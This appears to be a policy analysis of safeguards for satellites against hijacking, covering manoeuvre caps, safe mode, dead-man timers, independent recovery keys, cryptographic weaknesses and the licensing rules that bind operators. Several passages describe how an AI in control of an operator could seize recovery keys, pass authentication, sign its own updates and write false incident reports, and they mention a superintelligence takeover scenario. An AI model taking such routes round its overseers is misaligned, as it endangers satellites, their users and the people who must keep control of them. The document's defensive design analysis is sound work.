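A satellite needs a total velocity change of about 130 metres a second to climb from 550 km to 800 km, where debris lasts much longer. If its hardware limited velocity changes to a total of 10 cm a second per day, it could still avoid a collision with one orbit's warning, but the climb would take more than three and a half years instead of about two months.

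A cap on the size of a satellite's manoeuvres would do little to prevent a deliberate collision. After a day, a 10 cm a second change in speed leaves a satellite about 26 km from where it would otherwise have been, which could turn a near miss into a hit. Designers would have to limit the purpose of a manoeuvre as well as its size. An independent program on the satellite could compare each planned burn with the predicted paths of other objects and block any burn that raised the risk of a collision.

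| Design | Harm it prevents | Harm it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each burn | A sudden large change of orbit | Many small burns in the same direction | Very late warnings may need a bigger burn |
| Cap on the total per day or week | A climb to a higher orbit within months | A collision that needs only a small push | Launch, disposal and solar storms need exceptions |
| Check on purpose | Burns that raise the predicted risk | Harm based on false tracking data | Needs good data and enough computing power |
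| Delay for a human veto | Burns that a person recognises as harmful | Burns that look normal | Too slow for late warnings |

A daily cap on manoeuvres, combined with a check of each manoeuvre's purpose, looks like the best arrangement for routine collision avoidance. Operators could require two signatures for larger manoeuvres, such as raising a new satellite to its working orbit, without making the satellites less safe, because these are rarely urgent. The limits need to be hard to change, since an intruder who can raise the cap with a single command will do that first. However, if nobody can ever raise the cap, a design mistake could lead to the loss of the satellite.

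This solution doesn't work for Golden Dome's interceptors. A communication satellite's urgent manoeuvres are small, and its dangerous ones can wait. But an interceptor's most dangerous action is also its most urgent, so the designers can't limit the software to harmless decisions.

### When the ground goes silent

Most satellites have a safe mode. If something goes wrong, the satellite points its solar panels at the Sun, switches off equipment it doesn't need and waits for instructions. This protects the satellite but not necessarily others nearby, because a satellite in safe mode may stop manoeuvring to avoid collisions.

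To keep avoiding collisions, a satellite needs fresh tracking data, because predictions of other objects' positions lose accuracy within days. It might get the data from other satellites by laser, or through a separate broadcast channel that carries collision warnings but can't carry commands. Such a channel would also help a government cut off an AI's commands without causing collisions.

Designers also have to decide what a satellite should do if it never regains contact. A timer, similar to the dead man's switch that Leicht proposes for computing in orbit, could make the satellite steer itself down into the atmosphere after, say, 30 days without a valid message. But anyone who blocked the link for that long could destroy the fleet, or threaten to. A longer timer would make that threat harder to carry out but leave dead satellites in orbit for longer. The timer also wouldn't stop an AI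 that could send the reset message, unless that message required a key the AI didn't have.

An independent recovery path is meant for a satellite that is still in contact but no longer carries out its owner's commands. It needs its own receiver and keys, and a small program in memory that nobody can overwrite. On a signal from the owner, the program would erase the current software and restore a trusted copy. An intruder who had rewritten everything else would lose control, provided the owner had also fixed the flaw that let the intruder in.

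If the operator keeps the recovery keys in the same control centre as its ordinary keys, an AI that takes over the centre will get both. If a government holds them, foreign customers may worry that it could take over the service. Limiting the recovery signal to restoring the original software would reduce both problems, because its holder couldn't use it to move the satellite or read its traffic. Even then, the holder could keep the satellite out of service by resetting it repeatedly.

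### What the December 2026 cryptography statement means for satellites

All these checks on commands and software depend on nobody being able to forge a tag or a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or mention satellites.

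They urged everyone to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and are moving their own systems to it by mid-2027. The switch mainly replaces public-key algorithms, which use one secret key and one public key, so the weaknesses are probably in those.

If an attacker could break public-key algorithms, a satellite's ordinary command link might be safer than the systems around it. The tags that authenticate commands can rely on a single shared key and different mathematics. Public-key algorithms are more likely to protect software signatures, staff logins and the connections between an operator, its cloud provider and its ground stations. An attacker who broke one of these algorithms might get a harmful update accepted, or reach the control centre and have it issue valid commands. Operators rarely publish which algorithms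 they use, so nobody outside the industry can say how many satellites are exposed.

AI models can also help researchers find weaknesses in shared-key methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July the company's researchers used an AI model to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The attack doesn't affect any system in use.

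The security of the post-quantum replacements is also less certain than it was. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in the same week that weakened the mathematics behind two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said this was not a practical break, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. The undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that research and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

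The safest response to this uncertainty is to build satellites whose cryptography the operator can replace. Replacing it is harder in orbit than on the ground. Kaczmarek notes that satellites often stay in service for more than 15 years, that their capacity for uploads is limited, and that a failed update could disable them. If the designers built the algorithm into a chip, no update can change it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for US national security systems, has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

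ML-DSA signatures are also large. The smallest takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. On a command link of 2 kilobits a second, like the one Nordeen described in 1996, sending it would take almost ten seconds instead of a quarter of a second. That delay hardly matters for one large software update but would be a nuisance for every command, which is a good reason to keep using shared keys for commands.

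DiMolfetta also reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications to read later. Recorded commands are less useful to them than recorded secrets, because the satellite's counter has since advanced and it would reject the old commands. The recordings would become dangerous if an attacker could use them to work out a key still in use, so operators should change their keys regularly.

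Keeping the weaknesses secret gives operators time to prepare for human attackers and less capable AI. Secrecy offers less protection against the superintelligence in the takeover scenario, which could probably find the same weaknesses by itself.

### Which rules bind operators

Most of the rules written specifically for satellite security are voluntary.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
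|---|---|---|---|
| US Space Policy Directive 5 | Federal agencies; only advice for operators | Command links, ground systems, recovery of control | Dates from 2020 |
| NIST guidance for commercial satellites (IR 8270) | Nobody | Managing security risks | Available |
| FCC licensing | Operators that need a US licence | Radio use and disposal of old satellites | The FCC adopted a new framework in July 2026 |
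| NSA rules on cryptography | Buyers and suppliers of US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms | Mandatory for new purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The US armed forces | Human judgement over the use of force | 2023 version |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large operators of ground infrastructure | Security measures and incident reports | In force, through national laws |
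| EU Space Act | Would bind operators that serve the EU, including foreign ones | Safety, security and sustainability | Still a proposal |
| ENISA's 2025 recommendations | Nobody | Security of commercial satellites | Available |

Space Policy Directive 5 contains most of the right ideas. It recommends that operators plan how to keep or recover control of a spacecraft and protect command links for the whole mission. But it says only that operators "should consider" specific measures, based on their own assessment of the risk. The NIST framework is also non-regulatory, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NIST IR 8270 document addresses cybersecurity risk management*.

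Engineers have also written voluntary standards. In July, the engineering association IEEE (2026) published a process for designing secure space systems component by component. It covers the ground system, the spacecraft, the link and the layer that connects them, according to IEEE's *Space System Cybersecurity Design Standard Working Group*. ISO's *Space systems — Cybersecurity management requirements and recommendations* (2024) is more general and leaves out detailed security requirements. Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is promoting new guidance on detecting attacks on board satellites. A customer, an insurer or a licensing authority could make any of these compulsory by writing it into a contract or licence.

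The FCC is in the best position to require these safeguards in the United States, because a company needs its licence to operate. In 2018 it considered requiring satellites with propulsion to encrypt their command links, but it left the requirement out of the debris rules it adopted in 2020. The main aim of its new licensing framework, Part 100, is speed. Forrester (2026) reports in *FCC* that the framework should cut reviews from years to months or even weeks, and Bennet (2026) adds in *FCC Overhauls Space and Earth Station Licensing Rules* that it also focuses on national security. Faster reviews leave less time to examine an unusual design, but checking for a standard safeguard such as signed updates need not take long.

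European law goes further for ground systems. The NIS2 directive requires the operators it covers to manage security risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Large companies can face fines of €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive's space category covers ground infrastructure, so it applies much more clearly to a control centre than to the software on a satellite.

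The Space Act would fill much of that gap. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's industry committee backed it in November by 72 votes to one. The committee wants to bring the Act's measures within the scope of NIS2. It also wants decisions that let foreign operators serve the EU under comparable rules at home to expire after four years, or five if extended. The EU would then regularly have to reconsider whether those rules were good enough.

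National governments are a bigger obstacle to the proposed EU Space Act. They rejected a third rewrite, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026), and the Act can't become law until they and the Parliament agree on a text. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers advice, such as building in security from the start and testing commercial parts. CYSAT reported in November that the agency had marked space as a cyber "risk zone".

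The US policy on autonomous weapons is more binding but covers much less. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy would cover an interceptor in orbit but not an unarmed satellite that maneuvers to avoid debris. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the Pentagon can change it without congressional approval.

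### The Space Review's four proposals

The Space Review argues that governments could prevent most of the danger through licence conditions, without a new treaty or technology. It calls the costs "modest" but gives no figures, so the assessments of cost and effect below are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Likely cost | Effect on the article's 200-satellite scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Require signed updates, multi-factor authentication and safe behaviour after a loss of command | Low per satellite in a large fleet, higher for a university with one | Stronger authentication might have stopped the first break-in, through a contractor's stolen login |
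| Require heavier satellites to have two independent propulsion systems and automatic avoidance | High | Could have kept the satellites dodging, if the attackers could not alter both systems |
| Require operators to report failed commands, odd manoeuvres and intrusions | Low in money, but unwelcome to operators | Would have warned other operators and made the cause clearer |
| Invest in removing debris | Very high | Would have helped only after the collisions |

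The second propulsion system is the hardest of these safeguards to call modest. If it added 20 kg to each satellite, it would add $30,000 per satellite to launch costs at the current price of about $1,500 per kg. For a constellation of 10,000, that is $300 million, excluding the equipment itself. Adding a second, separate controller to a single propulsion system would be cheaper and would protect against most cyberattacks, though not against a broken thruster.

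Reporting attacks costs little, but it goes against operators' interests. The Space Review points out that an insurer may pay for an accidental fault but not for an attack, and that admitting to an attack could put an operator's licence at risk. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to miss the most important cases. Regulators would need some way to verify reports, such as access to the satellites' command records.

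The proposals focus on intruders, but an AI that the operator had put in charge could pass the authentication checks, sign the updates and write the incident reports itself. Licences could also require that no AI system both prepare and approve a major command, and that people keep the recovery keys on equipment the AI can't reach. Owners who wanted to misuse their own satellites could still ignore these rules until a regulator caught them.

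### Protecting the satellites or needing them less

Governments could also fund backup clocks and navigation systems on the ground. These reduce what anyone gains by capturing a satellite, although they don't make it harder to capture. They also help when a solar storm, a jammer or the satellite's lawful owner disrupts service, which better command security would not prevent. Backups are easier to test than command security, because a phone company can disconnect a satellite antenna and see how long its network lasts, but no operator can try every possible way into its own control centre.

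Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a week without satellite navigation would cost the UK £7.64 billion. A national backup system that cost £500 million and prevented half of that loss would be worth its cost if the chance of one such week during its lifetime were above about 13 percent. A government might build one even if the chance were lower, because a backup would also make threats to cause an outage less effective.

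Ground-based backups can't replace every satellite service. A backup clock can't restore a ship's internet connection, and no system on the ground can protect an orbit from collisions. Where the main risk is the loss of navigation and timing, additional money is probably better spent on backups than on command safeguards, since the military already guards GPS closely. For large commercial constellations, command safeguards should come first, especially limits on the thrusters and a separate way to regain control.
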